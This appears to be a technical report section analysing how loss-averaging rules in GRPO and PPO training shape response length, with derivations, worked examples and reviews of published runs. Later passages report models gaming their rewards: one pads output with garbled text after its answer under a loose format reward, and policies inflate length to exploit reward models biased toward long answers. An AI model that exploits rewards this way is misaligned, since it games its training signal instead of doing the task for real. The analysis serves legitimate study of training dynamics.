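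All of this assumes that the trainer does not divide by length. If it uses the per-response mean, the squared size of a response's contribution is proportional to $L/L^2$, or $1/L$, under the same assumption about token scores. The baseline that keeps the contributions smallest then weights rewards by *inverse* length, $\mathbb{E}[R/L]/\mathbb{E}[1/L]$. Schwab shows that this baseline gives the per-response mean a definite objective, the success rate weighted by inverse length. In the running example the baseline is 0.83, and the plain mean lies between it and OPO's 0.2. Adding OPO's baseline to a trainer that divides by length therefore moves the baseline in the wrong direction.

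In Schwab's three-response example, replacing the baseline of 0.9 with the inverse-length baseline of 0.991 corrects the update. The wrong response's logit falls by 0.00099, while those of the short and long correct responses rise by 0.00092 and 0.00007. When each response has its own logit and rewards are 0 or 1, this baseline always raises the logits of correct responses and lowers those of wrong ones. When responses share parameters, only the weighted success rate is guaranteed to rise. In the example, that rate is already 99.1%, although the policy fails one time in ten.

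## Predicting which way response length will move

Published claims about how averaging rules affect response length contradict each other. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, argue that the per-response mean makes correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns only that the per-response mean may favour shorter outputs. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with a plain sum over tokens, concluded that continuing would make responses grow without bound, and switched to dividing by response length. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, likewise says that the token mean rewards length.

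Liu and colleagues start from the weight of each token. Under the per-response mean, each token of a long wrong response is penalized less than each token of a short one. Tang and colleagues start from the weight of each response. When token losses are summed, a long correct response has more influence than a short one. Both premises are true, but neither is enough to predict how length will change. Summing also gives long wrong responses more influence, and those push length down.

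The per-response mean spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over its many tokens, while the token mean gives every token the same penalty, however long the response is. Verma's guide mixes up the two kinds of weight when it attributes the token mean's supposed bias to the thinly spread penalty.

### Length inside the reward

The identity $\mathbb{E}[fS]=\nabla\mathbb{E}[f]$ gives another way to read the per-response mean. Its expected update, $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)S/L]$, is the policy gradient that a trainer would get if the grader returned

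$$f=\frac{R-b}{L}$$

with the baseline $b$ frozen at its current value. So a checker may ignore length entirely, and the per-response mean will still put length into the effective reward. For correct responses this reward is positive and largest when they are short. For wrong responses it is negative and closest to zero when they are long. Under the token mean, the effective reward in a large batch is $(R-b)/\mathbb{E}[L]$, which is the same for all correct responses and the same for all wrong ones.

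To get from rewards to lengths, we need to know how probabilities respond to an update. In the simplest model, each response's probability can be adjusted on its own and training follows the natural gradient. Schwab gives the resulting equation, which biologists know as the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,\big(f_i-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

A response becomes more likely if its effective reward is above average, just as a variant spreads in a population if it reproduces faster than average.

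We treat the four responses in the running example as four equally likely outcomes. The baseline is the success rate, 0.5. A response's growth rate is its effective reward minus the average effective reward. All values are in thousandths.

| Response | Token mean: effective reward | Growth rate | Per-response mean: effective reward | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, correct | +1.00 | +1.00 | +5.00 | +3.67 |
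| 300 tokens, correct | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.67 | +0.33 |
| 600 tokens, wrong | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.83 | −2.17 |
| 1,000 tokens, wrong | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 | −1.83 |

### Two formulas for the change in length

Multiplying each $dp_i/dt$ by the response's length and adding up gives the change in mean length, which is $\mathrm{Cov}(L,f)$. For the token mean, this is the covariance of length and reward divided by the mean length. For the per-response mean,

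$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(L,\frac{R-b}{L}\Big)=\mathbb{E}[R-b]-\mathbb{E}[L]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{L}\Big]$$

If the baseline is the mean reward, the first term is zero and the last expectation is the covariance of $R$ and $1/L$. The two rates are then

$$\text{token mean: }\ \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}\qquad\qquad \text{per-response mean: }\ -\,\mathbb{E}[L]\;\mathrm{Cov}\Big(R,\frac1L\Big)$$

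Both formulas come from the derivation above, not from a published paper. The constant divisor gives the same result as the token mean with $M$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[L]$.

Evolutionary biologists have long called this covariance form the Price equation. In their version, the mean of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms in general and notes that it only rearranges the definition of a change in a mean.

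Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested it on small language models trained with GRPO. One trait they measured was how far a model's answers followed a user's wrong hint when training rewarded only correct answers. After 100 updates, the summed covariances were within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over three runs. But they computed those covariances from the probabilities before and after each update, and they describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting. The two formulas above do give forecasts, because they include an assumption about how an update will change the probabilities, which is the part that can fail.

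### What happens to the four responses

The average of $LR$ is 100, and the mean length times the success rate is 250, so $\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)$ is −150. Dividing by 500 gives −0.30. The average of $R/L$ is 0.00333 and the average of $1/L$ is 0.004, so $\mathrm{Cov}(R,1/L)$ is 0.00133. Multiplying by −500 gives −0.67. The same method works within the groups of correct and wrong responses. The table shows the change in mean length, in tokens per unit of step size, for a very small step.

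| Mean length of | Token mean | Per-response mean |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| Correct responses | 0 | −0.17 |
| Wrong responses | 0 | +0.03 |
| All responses, if the two longer ones are correct instead | +0.30 | +0.67 |

Mean length falls faster under the per-response mean (−0.67 versus −0.30 under the token mean) mostly because the success rate also rises twice as fast here. For each percentage point of success gained, mean length falls by 6.0 tokens under the token mean and by 6.7 under the per-response mean.

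In this model, Liu and colleagues are right about the two groups whatever the response lengths are. Let $J$ be the success rate, and let $\kappa$ be $\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[1/L]$ within a group, written $\kappa_+$ for correct responses and $\kappa_-$ for wrong ones. It is 1 if all the group's responses are equally long and more than 1 otherwise. The mean length of correct responses changes by $-(1-J)(\kappa_+-1)$ and that of wrong responses by $+J(\kappa_--1)$. In the example, $\kappa_+$ is 1.33 and $\kappa_-$ is 1.07.

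Overall length still falls because wrong responses become rarer, even though they get longer. Of the total change of −0.67, −0.60 comes from correct responses replacing wrong ones and −0.07 from changes in length within the groups.

So the weights don't imply that GRPO inflates length overall. If wrong answers to a prompt are generally longer, then under this model the per-response mean will shorten responses. Wrong answers often are longer. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured average lengths on a set of competition problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and wrong ones 11,519. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the averages were 529 and 1,107. But these figures pool many problems, and hard problems tend to produce answers that are both longer and more often wrong.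 GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the covariance within each prompt is what matters, and it may be weaker.

The per-response mean can increase overall length if some wrong answers are very short. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a wrong guess of 100 tokens, a correct solution of 500, or a rambling wrong answer of 1,000. The token mean changes length by −0.02, and the per-response mean changes it by +0.41. Liu and colleagues describe the mechanism: the per-response mean penalizes the short guess heavily and the long wrong answer only lightly.

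The worry in *Ring-Zero* corresponds to the last row of the table. If a base model starts with short answers and succeeds more often when it reasons at length, both the sum over tokens and the per-response mean make responses longer. Dividing by length slows growth among the correct responses, but in this model it reverses the overall trend only if the correct group also contains some very short responses.

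The difference in length between correct and wrong responses is a better sign that training used the per-response mean than overall length is. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that wrong responses were much longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 base model was trained with this rule. The simple model predicts that the rule makes wrong responses longer relative to correct ones if lengths vary within each group.

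A theoretical paper, *TIC-GRPO* (2025), also finds a lasting effect of the division. Its bound on how closely GRPO approaches a point where the policy gradient is zero contains a term for the variance of response lengths relative to their mean, which larger batches and groups don't shrink. Because this is only an upper bound, we can't use it to predict whether responses get longer or shorter.

### Does accuracy decide the direction?

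Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), who introduced LUSPO in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue instead that under the per-response mean, high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. The idea is that the preference for short correct answers should dominate when most responses are correct, and the preference for long wrong answers when most are wrong.

The baseline cancels this effect. With rewards of 0 and 1, both covariances contain accuracy only through the factor $J(1-J)$:

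$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)=J(1-J)\,(\bar L_+-\bar L_-),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}\Big(R,\frac1L\Big)=J(1-J)\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the mean length and $\mu$ the mean inverse length, with plus for correct responses and minus for wrong ones. Accuracy affects how fast length changes, but the sign depends on which group is longer. When correct responses are rare, each one has a large advantage, and when they are common, each has a small one. With the same four lengths and different success rates, the changes are:

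| Success rate | Token mean | Per-response mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| 50% | −0.30 | −0.67 |
| 90% | −0.21 | −0.12 |

The prediction does hold if the baseline differs from the prompt's own success rate. Suppose length is unrelated to correctness. The per-response mean changes length by $(b-J)(\kappa-1)$. For the four lengths together $\kappa$ is 2, so with a fixed baseline of 0.5, length rises by 0.4 at 10% accuracy and falls by 0.4 at 90%. Length doesn't change if the baseline is the prompt's own success rate. The token mean doesn't change length with either baseline, because adding a constant to the reward leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)$ unchanged.

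Some training methods sample one response per prompt and use the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Schwab describes one, FlashREINFORCE, which also averages token losses within each response. In the simple model, it would lengthen responses to prompts that are harder than the batch average and shorten responses to easier ones.

Liu, Yin and colleagues say that correct and wrong responses roughly balance in GRPO, so the effect there is small. They expect a larger effect in GSPO, which uses one probability ratio per response, because its clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. The simple model is consistent with this. It gives a change of −0.125 for the four lengths if length is unrelated to correctness, half of the responses are correct, and clipping removes half of the weight of the wrong ones. This change comes from clipping combined with division by length,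 and would be zero without the division.

### When the loss drifts away from zero

The token mean's coupling of sign and length also moves the logged loss away from zero. In the running example, the correct responses contain 400 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones 1,600 tokens with −0.5, so before the first update the objective is

$$\frac{0.5\times400-0.5\times1600}{2000}=-0.30$$

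The imbalance would be exactly zero under the per-response mean, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. *Balanced Aggregation* shows the imbalance in the loss curves of its training runs and treats it as a bias in the update.

The predicted change in length is also −0.30 because, with a group-mean baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the starting objective for one prompt is the covariance of length and reward in that group, divided by the group's mean length. A drift in the logged loss therefore indicates that wrong answers are longer than correct ones, but it isn't evidence that the update points the wrong way.

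Using the length-weighted baseline of 0.2 instead would make the objective zero. It would also raise every advantage by 0.3, which would change the summed gradient by 0.3 times the sum of the four scores. Scores average to zero over responses sampled from the current model, so the expected policy gradient would stay the same, except for the small-sample bias of a ratio estimator, which comes from the token mean's random denominator. The imbalance does add noise to individual batches.

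This argument requires samples from the current model. Suppose the old model chose between two tokens with equal probability at some position, and after a few updates their probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39. If the trainer reuses the old samples without weighting them by probability ratios, the average score for the first token's log-odds is 0.5 × 0.39 − 0.5 × 0.61, or −0.11. If every sample also has a leftover advantage of −0.3, the average gradient is +0.033, so the token that has already gained probability gains more.

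With the usual probability ratio for each token, the average is zero again, so reusing samples doesn't cause this problem by itself. Clipping changes the result because the second token's ratio is 0.78, below PPO's limit of 0.8, so a negative advantage on it has no effect. If both tokens have an advantage of −0.3, only the first one's term remains, and it lowers that token's log-odds by 0.071. The leftover advantage now pulls the model back toward the old one. In either case, long wrong answers can affect the expected update in a way they can't when every batch is fresh.

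### Explanations based on the size of the loss

Fatemi and colleagues argue instead that responses grow because training minimises the loss, which is smaller for longer responses when the reward is negative. They derive this for PPO with a common way of estimating advantages, in which the final reward's influence shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ for each token further from the end. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantages of a long response add up to about 20 times the difference between the final reward and the value model's last prediction. Dividing this total by length gives a smaller average for longer responses. If the difference is −0.5, the loss is about 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000.

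As evidence, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew. But by their formula, the loss would fall as responses grew for any reason, so the correlation doesn't show what made them grow.

The optimiser takes the sampled lengths as given and changes only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, but the explanation also treats length as something the optimiser can choose to lower the loss. This explanation and the one based on the effective reward $(R-b)/L$ give different predictions when $\lambda=1$, or in GRPO, where every token of a response has the same advantage. A response's average loss is then the negative of its advantage at any length, so the size of the loss gives no reason for length to change, while the effective reward still does.

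Fatemi and colleagues object to Liu and colleagues' argument on the grounds that a longer response increases the numerator as well as the denominator, because it has more token terms to add up. It does, but the policy gradient contains the same sum, so taking the per-response mean multiplies each response's contribution to that gradient by exactly $1/L$ times a constant.

They then prove that when a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its end marker reduces the loss, which favours continuing. This holds under all three averaging rules, so it can't explain a difference between them. It also leaves out the rest of the response. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens contains one decision to stop and 999 decisions to go on, and a negative advantage makes all of them less likely. They also prove that, of two correct responses, the shorter one usually gets the stronger reinforcement,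 because of the ratio of their lengths. So on correct answers they agree with Liu and colleagues.

### Shared parameters and the decision to stop

Real models can't adjust each response on its own. The opposite extreme is a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of stopping, which it uses at every position. If the probability of stopping is $h$, the mean length is $1/h$ and a response of length $L$ has the score

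$$(1-h)-(L-1)h=1-hL$$

If the mean length is 500 tokens, a 1,000-token response has a score of −1 and a 100-token response has a score of +0.8. If both are wrong and have an advantage of −0.5, the long one raises the log-odds of stopping by 0.5 and the short one lowers them by 0.4. So a negative advantage can encourage either shorter or longer responses. Dividing by length changes these contributions to +0.0005 and −0.004, so the short response has eight times as much influence as the long one, and the model learns to write longer responses.

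This change barely affects the two length formulas. With the mean reward as the baseline, the log-odds of stopping move by $-\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)/\mathbb{E}[L]^2$ under the token mean and by $\mathrm{Cov}(R,1/L)$ under the per-response mean. Converting to length gives the earlier rates times $1-h$, which is 0.998 here. The agreement between two such different models makes the predicted signs more credible, but a language model lies somewhere between them. Its probability of stopping depends on what it has written, and learning to solve one kind of problem can change how long it writes on another.

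The simple model may miss an effect seen in one experiment. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Response length rose sharply early in training when advantages were divided by the standard deviation. In separate runs with only the positive or only the negative advantages, the early rise appeared only with the negative ones.

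Early rewards took two values, 0 and 0.1. In that case, without division by length, the simple model predicts that both runs move length in the same direction, because raising the probability of every better response has the same effect on relative probabilities as lowering the probability of every worse one. Either division by length or shared parameters must therefore explain the difference between the runs. My guess is that lowering the probability of sampled tokens shifts probability to unusual ones, and text that starts with unusual tokens takes longer to end.

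The optimiser adds further uncertainty. Adam scales each parameter's step separately, so the change in length can have the opposite sign to the covariance if the parameters that control length get unusually small or large steps. Adam also averages roughly the last ten gradients at its usual setting, so responses may keep growing for a while after the covariance has changed sign.

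## What training runs show about length when only correctness is rewarded

When only correctness is rewarded, responses may grow longer because longer reasoning is more often correct or because the averaging rule favours length. Telling these causes apart requires two runs that differ only in the averaging rule, but most published comparisons change something else as well.

### Growth that outlasts the reward

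Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model twice, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, on questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. At first, response length rose with the reward in both runs. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were also substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

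Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, after further pretraining it on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length, so they warn against taking the joint rise as a sign that the model is learning to reason at length, as many researchers would. They plot the lengths but don't tabulate them or state how many seeds they ran, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

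Besides changing the averaging rule, Dr. GRPO stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this second change can also affect length. In the previous section's simple model, a prompt's effect on length is proportional to $J(1-J)$, where $J$ is its success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation changes this to $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$. The effect of a prompt that the model solves one time in eight, relative to one it solves half the time, is then about 50% larger than without the division. If hard prompts take longer responses to solve, GRPO would lengthen responses more than Dr. GRPO even with the same averaging rule. The Countdown experiments on skill composition make this plausible, because length rose sharply early in training when the trainer divided by the standard deviation.

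Liu and colleagues also measured response lengths in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for its growing responses, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. These are the averages on 500 MATH questions, in characters:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong responses | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Wrong answers were already longer than correct ones before reinforcement learning, probably because more of them came from hard questions. During training, both became about eight times as long, and the ratio between them hardly changed (1.67 before, 1.65 after). In the simple model, the per-response mean favors shorter correct answers over longer ones, so that preference can't explain why correct answers grew eightfold. It may have lengthened wrong answers further, but the stable ratio gives no evidence of this. The averages exclude responses that hit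 the token limit, so they could understate the growth.

### Runs that keep the standard deviation

Three later comparisons keep the division by the standard deviation and change only the division by length.

Liu, Yin and colleagues compared GSPO with LUSPO, which cancels GSPO's division by length, by training two text models with each method on competition problems with integer answers. Tang and colleagues compared the per-response mean with a plain sum over tokens, training a 104-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. In *Falcon Perception-HD*, Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026) compared the per-response mean with a constant divisor. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model lists every object of a requested kind in an image, so an image with many such objects needs a long output.

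| Model | With division by length | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |
| Ling-2.5-flash-Base (104B) | length stays flat | length grows |
| Falcon Perception (0.6B), images with over 300 objects | F1 of 61.2 | F1 of 69.8 |

F1 is high only if the model finds most of the objects and most of its detections are correct. Chaybouti and colleagues compare one run per rule, and the other two groups don't say how many seeds they used.

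In the first three rows, responses are longer without the division, by 51% and 63% where figures are available. But Liu and colleagues found that removing the division in Dr. GRPO restrained the growth in response length.

The formulas for the change in length allow both outcomes. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses: two correct ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong ones of 182 tokens each. The token mean lengthens responses because the correct ones are longer on average. The per-response mean leaves the average length almost unchanged because it gives the short correct response so much weight. Tang and colleagues saw this pattern.

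In the earlier example with a short wrong guess, a correct solution and a rambling wrong answer, length rises only under the per-response mean, which matches the Dr. GRPO pattern. The effect of removing the division by response length therefore depends on how long the correct and wrong responses to each prompt are, which can't be determined from averages over a whole benchmark.

### How clean these comparisons are

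The LUSPO comparison changes one factor in the loss, but its reward also depends slightly on length. Liu, Yin and colleagues reward correctness and format, and subtract up to 0.3 from the reward for responses longer than 28,672 tokens. This penalty can't explain why LUSPO's responses are longer, because it discourages length. It also probably applied to few responses, since average lengths were between 2,600 and 11,000 tokens.

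A bigger limitation is that the comparison used GSPO's clipping. The trainer made eight updates per batch, and after the first, clipping can remove whole responses from the gradient. If it removes more wrong responses than correct ones, as Liu, Yin and colleagues argue, the 51% and 63% measure the combined effect of the division and the clipping, and removing the division from ordinary GRPO would have a smaller effect. The longer responses also scored higher on mathematics tests, so the extra length wasn't all verbosity.

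The comparison by Tang and colleagues also changes the size of the gradient, because a sum over several thousand tokens is several thousand times larger than a mean. Step size is unlikely to explain the difference in length, since Adam cancels most of the change in gradient size and lengths were much the same when they tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 millionths. The penalty for drifting from a reference model is harder to rule out. If its strength stayed fixed, it would restrain the model far more under the per-response mean, where the policy loss is thousands of times smaller, and that alone might keep length flat. Tang and colleagues don't specify whether they rescaled the penalty.

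Changing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two averaging rules in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which reports success rates for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the token mean did slightly better than the per-response mean (21.1% against 20.2%). At 0.00003, it did worse (21.5% against 24.4%). A comparison of response lengths at a single learning rate could also reverse at a different one.

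The comparison by Chaybouti and colleagues has the fewest confounds. They made only one update per batch and used no PPO-style clipping. With their optimisers, Muon and Lion, the overall size of the gradient has little effect on the update. But they measured F1, not output length, so their results are only weak, mixed evidence that the per-response mean made the model stop too early. The constant divisor scored far higher on images with over 300 objects, but the per-response mean led by 78.7 to 74.5 on images with 200 to 300, where stopping early should also lower F1.

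Chaybouti and colleagues attribute their result to the greater weight that the per-response mean gives each token of a short output. But that weight also applies when the advantage is negative. Their reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false detection, so a short output for a crowded image usually has a negative advantage, and the per-response mean strongly discourages it. If the better outputs are consistently longer, the simple model predicts that outputs will lengthen under both rules. The per-response mean would still favour the shorter of two good outputs, which might explain the worse results on the most crowded images.

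### The same division, opposite directions

Liu, Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text as input, on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science. Responses got longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. They write both methods with a division by length and changed only the loss between runs, so the difference would come from the probability ratio and its clipping.

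However, the training runs mainly used verl, whose GRPO example scripts use the token mean, and the published training settings don't include the averaging mode. If the GRPO run used the library's default, the averaging rule changed along with the clipping.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the method fixed and changing the data. GSPO shortened responses when the model trained on ViRL39K alone, but lengthened them when Liu, Yin and colleagues mixed in competition mathematics. They attribute the increase to the mathematics problems needing more complex reasoning. The reversal fits the formulas, in which the sign of the effect on length depends on whether the correct responses to a prompt are longer than the wrong ones. The averaging rule still mattered, since LUSPO's responses stayed longer than GSPO's on the mixed data.

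Tang and colleagues compared four methods on their 104-billion-parameter model and also found little growth in length under GSPO. Length grew faster under DAPO and CISPO than under GRPO. (CISPO limits the probability ratio but lets every token keep contributing to the gradient.) Tang and colleagues attribute this faster growth to the stronger push that DAPO and CISPO give to improbable tokens. Because DAPO also clips differently from GRPO, its faster growth doesn't by itself show that the token mean lengthens responses.

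### Do wrong answers get longer?

The firmest prediction about the per-response mean is that it lengthens wrong answers relative to correct ones. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked at correct and wrong answers separately in *RL in Name Only?*. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 8,000 Countdown puzzles, each with three or four numbers to combine.

Besides GRPO, they used a simpler method that samples responses, checks them and makes the correct ones more likely. One version of it also makes the wrong ones less likely, with equal weight. They then measured lengths on 1,000 test puzzles:

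| Training | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | slightly longer | shorter at first, then much longer |
| Correct and wrong responses, equal weight | slightly longer | shorter at first, then much longer |
| Correct responses only | roughly constant | about as long as the correct ones |

The simple model reproduces the last column if the trainer divides by length. When training uses only correct responses, all wrong ones have an effective reward of zero, so they become less likely in equal proportion and their average length doesn't change. Once wrong responses are included in the loss, their average length rises only if the trainer divides by length. The slight growth among correct responses doesn't fit the model, in which the division should shorten them.

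Samineni and colleagues therefore blame the division by length, along with giving every token the same advantage. But they didn't compare runs with and without the division. They used verl, whose default averaging rule has changed over time, and they don't list which rule they used, so their GRPO runs may not have divided by length at all. Fatemi and colleagues derived that the averaged loss in PPO leads to longer wrong answers, but they didn't test a different averaging rule either.

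A change in which puzzles the model gets wrong could also produce this pattern. As training goes on, wrong answers become rarer, and a larger share of them are on hard puzzles. If a model learns to solve the three-number puzzles, its remaining mistakes are mostly on four-number ones, which have more combinations to try. The average wrong answer then gets longer even if the model writes no more than before on any given puzzle.

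The run trained on only correct responses is a partial check, because it also learned to solve many puzzles without its wrong answers getting longer. But it reached only 54% accuracy, compared with 71% for GRPO, so its remaining mistakes were probably on easier puzzles than GRPO's.

*R²PO* (2026) reports response lengths for a short GRPO run of 100 steps. On 100 grade-school mathematics questions, correct answers stayed at an average of 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This matches the predicted direction, but the wrong answers are only some of the 100 responses, so the 14-token difference may well be chance. The experiment compared GRPO with a new way of sampling responses and did not test a second averaging rule.

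### Wrong answers without the division

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (2025), Mu, Zeng and colleagues used about 40,000 mathematics problems to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They computed advantages from the whole group of responses as usual, then dropped either the correct or the wrong ones before updating the model. They did this with both standard GRPO and Liu and colleagues' variant, which removes the division by response length.

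They report accuracy and not length for these runs, but they tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A model that loses a lot of accuracy under the lower limit probably needs long responses. The losses below are in percentage points, first on the 2024 AIME competition and then on the 2023 AMC:

| Trained on | Loss with division by length | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses only | 5.3 and 4.8 | 4.9 and 4.2 |
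| Correct responses only | 3.8 and 2.4 | 3.7 and 2.6 |

If the division caused wrong-only training to produce long responses, removing it should bring the first row down towards the second. It closes 21% of the gap on AIME and 29% on AMC, and even that may be noise. Removing the division changed the losses by no more than about 0.5. When Mu and colleagues repeatedly evaluated another 1.5-billion-parameter model, averages over 64 runs still differed by up to 0.8 points on AIME and 0.5 on AMC.

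Training on wrong responses seems to produce a model that needs longer responses, whether or not the trainer divides by length. The simple model can't explain the difference that remains without this division. Shared parameters are the most likely reason, as in the Countdown experiments on skill composition.

All four models did better under the lower limit than the untrained one, which lost 9.6 and 10.4 points. Training on wrong responses therefore didn't obviously lengthen outputs here. It may only have shortened them less than training on correct ones did.

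### Growth on questions the model can already answer

Longer responses are easier to call verbose when the model could already solve the question. Tang and colleagues tracked the length of responses to simple questions that their model answered correctly at the first attempt. These responses kept getting longer during the first stage of training, which used the plain sum over tokens, and they call this growth "length inertia".

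Tang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write more tokens as a safe way to earn reward. But each response earns one score, which doesn't increase with length. If all sixteen sampled responses to a question earn full reward, every advantage is zero, so the question adds nothing to the policy gradient under any averaging rule. Responses to such questions must have grown longer because of updates on other questions, where longer working may have helped.

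Part of the growth may also come from which questions are counted. A question counts as solved if the model answers it correctly in the current batch, so the solved group includes harder questions as the model improves. Measuring a fixed set of questions throughout training would avoid this. Tang and colleagues also have no matching curve for the per-response mean, so their results can't be used to tell whether the averaging rule contributes to the inertia.

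In a further experiment, the extra length was useless. Part of the reward was for following a format, which at first required only that the reasoning sit between two tags. Responses grew much longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. Tang and colleagues then required a tagged answer followed immediately by the end marker, and the runaway growth stopped. Neither version of the reward measured length directly, but under the first the model lost no reward for continuing after its answer.

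### The token limit acts as a length penalty

A response that hits the token limit usually has no final answer, so a correctness checker gives it 0. The reward therefore penalizes overlong responses, even without an explicit length term. Raising the limit during training removes some of that penalty and lets responses grow, however token losses are averaged.

Tang and colleagues started with a limit of 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64,000, so the inertia they describe appeared while this penalty was getting weaker. In a direct comparison, responses under a 32,000-token limit were almost twice as long as those under a 16,000-token limit, but earned only a marginally higher reward.

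Mu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a correctness reward, under two different limits on response length. The model's responses initially averaged 6,057 tokens over four mathematics benchmarks. That average fell by 5.6% with a training limit of 8,192 tokens and by 7.6% with a limit of 4,096, while accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of its starting value. These figures may slightly overstate the effect, because they come from the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a point on a validation set.

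A tight limit on response length also makes averaging rules harder to compare. The rule that produces longer responses hits the limit more often, so more of its long answers receive zero reward, which narrows the difference in length between the two runs. This may have happened in the wrong-only experiment. Mu and colleagues trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens, while Fatemi and colleagues measured an average of 11,519 tokens for wrong answers from a distilled model of the same size. Dividing by length is supposed to reduce the per-token penalty on long wrong answers, but many of those answers would have been cut off before they finished.

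## Verbosity learned from a reward that favours length

No program can check whether advice is sensible or an explanation is clear, so developers of chat models rely on learned reward models and AI judges, which may score long answers higher. Changing the averaging rule doesn't remove this bias.

### How a reward model learns to prefer length

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's text output with a single number, the score $R$. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone preferred one response, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$. Training raises $\sigma(R(y^+)-R(y^-))$, the probability the model assigns to that preference, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, scoring longer responses higher is an easy way to raise this probability.

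Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three sets of such pairs. WebGPT records people's choices between answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers from technical forums by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogue replies written by a language model, which was sometimes instructed to be unhelpful. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on each set and another on a version of that set balanced by length, in which the preferred response was longer about as often as it was shorter.

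| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The reward models strongly favour length, even though the data favour it only mildly. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the model ranked each pair of responses during training. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. The longer response was the preferred one in most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter response was preferred in nearly all the pairs it ranked confidently but wrongly. A reward model seems to learn to favour length when the other differences between responses are too subtle for it to learn.

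Balancing removed the correlation in two of the three cases, but the WebGPT model was then barely better than chance. Balancing can also remove a preference that people really have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

### How much of PPO's gain came from length

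Singhal and colleagues then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against the unbalanced reward models. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

The reward rose too. To see how much of the gain remained at equal length, they sorted responses from before and after training by length into 20-token bins and compared the average rewards within each bin. If PPO had only replaced short responses with long ones of the same kind, the overall reward would have risen but the average in each bin would not. Gains within bins made up 2.0% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD.

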